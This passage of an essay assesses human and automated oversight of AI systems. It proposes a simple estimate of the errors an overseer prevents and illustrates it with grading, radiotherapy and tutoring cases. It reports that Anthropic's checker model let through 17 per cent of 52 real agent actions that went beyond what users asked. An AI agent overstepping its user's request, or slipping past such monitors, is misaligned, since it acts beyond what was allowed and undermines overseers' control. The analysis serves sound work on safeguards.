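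Anthropic's March post introduced an alternative, in which another model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In the company's test, this check let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The sample is small and the company tested its own product, but unlike the approval rate, the figure measures missed errors. To compare users with the automatic check, Anthropic would have to show users the same 52 actions mixed in with ordinary ones and count how many of the 52 they approved.

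### A test for an oversight post

Anyone who proposes human oversight as a safeguard can ask whether the person in that role could detect a specific error and stop it in the time available. Asking only whether a doctor oversees the system is of little use, because she may be well placed to notice a wrong age but unable to notice a badly calibrated score.

An estimate can be simple. The share of errors that an overseer prevents is the share of cases she examines, times the share of errors she recognises in those cases, times the share of recognised errors that she can stop in time. Take the 82 graded answers, and suppose that a proper check takes one minute. In 20 minutes an expert can examine 20 of them, or 24 per cent. If she recognises 80 per cent of the wrong grades she examines and can correct them all, she prevents about 20 per cent of the errors:

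$$0.24 \times 0.80 \times 1 \approx 0.20$$

She would do better than this if something directed her to the likely errors, and worse if tiredness made her careless. An organisation can replace the guesses with measurements by putting known errors into ordinary work and counting how many the overseer stops, with a safeguard that removes the rest before they reach anyone. It should run these tests at the end of a long shift as well as in the morning.

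The physicists in Panama could have caught a doubled treatment time if the hospital had set aside a few minutes for each plan. The tutors cannot catch an error in time if a student reads the answer before they do. When overseers cannot prevent an error, the organisation can give them more time, independent information or the power to stop the system. If it can do none of these, it needs another safeguard against that error and should not count the overseers as one.
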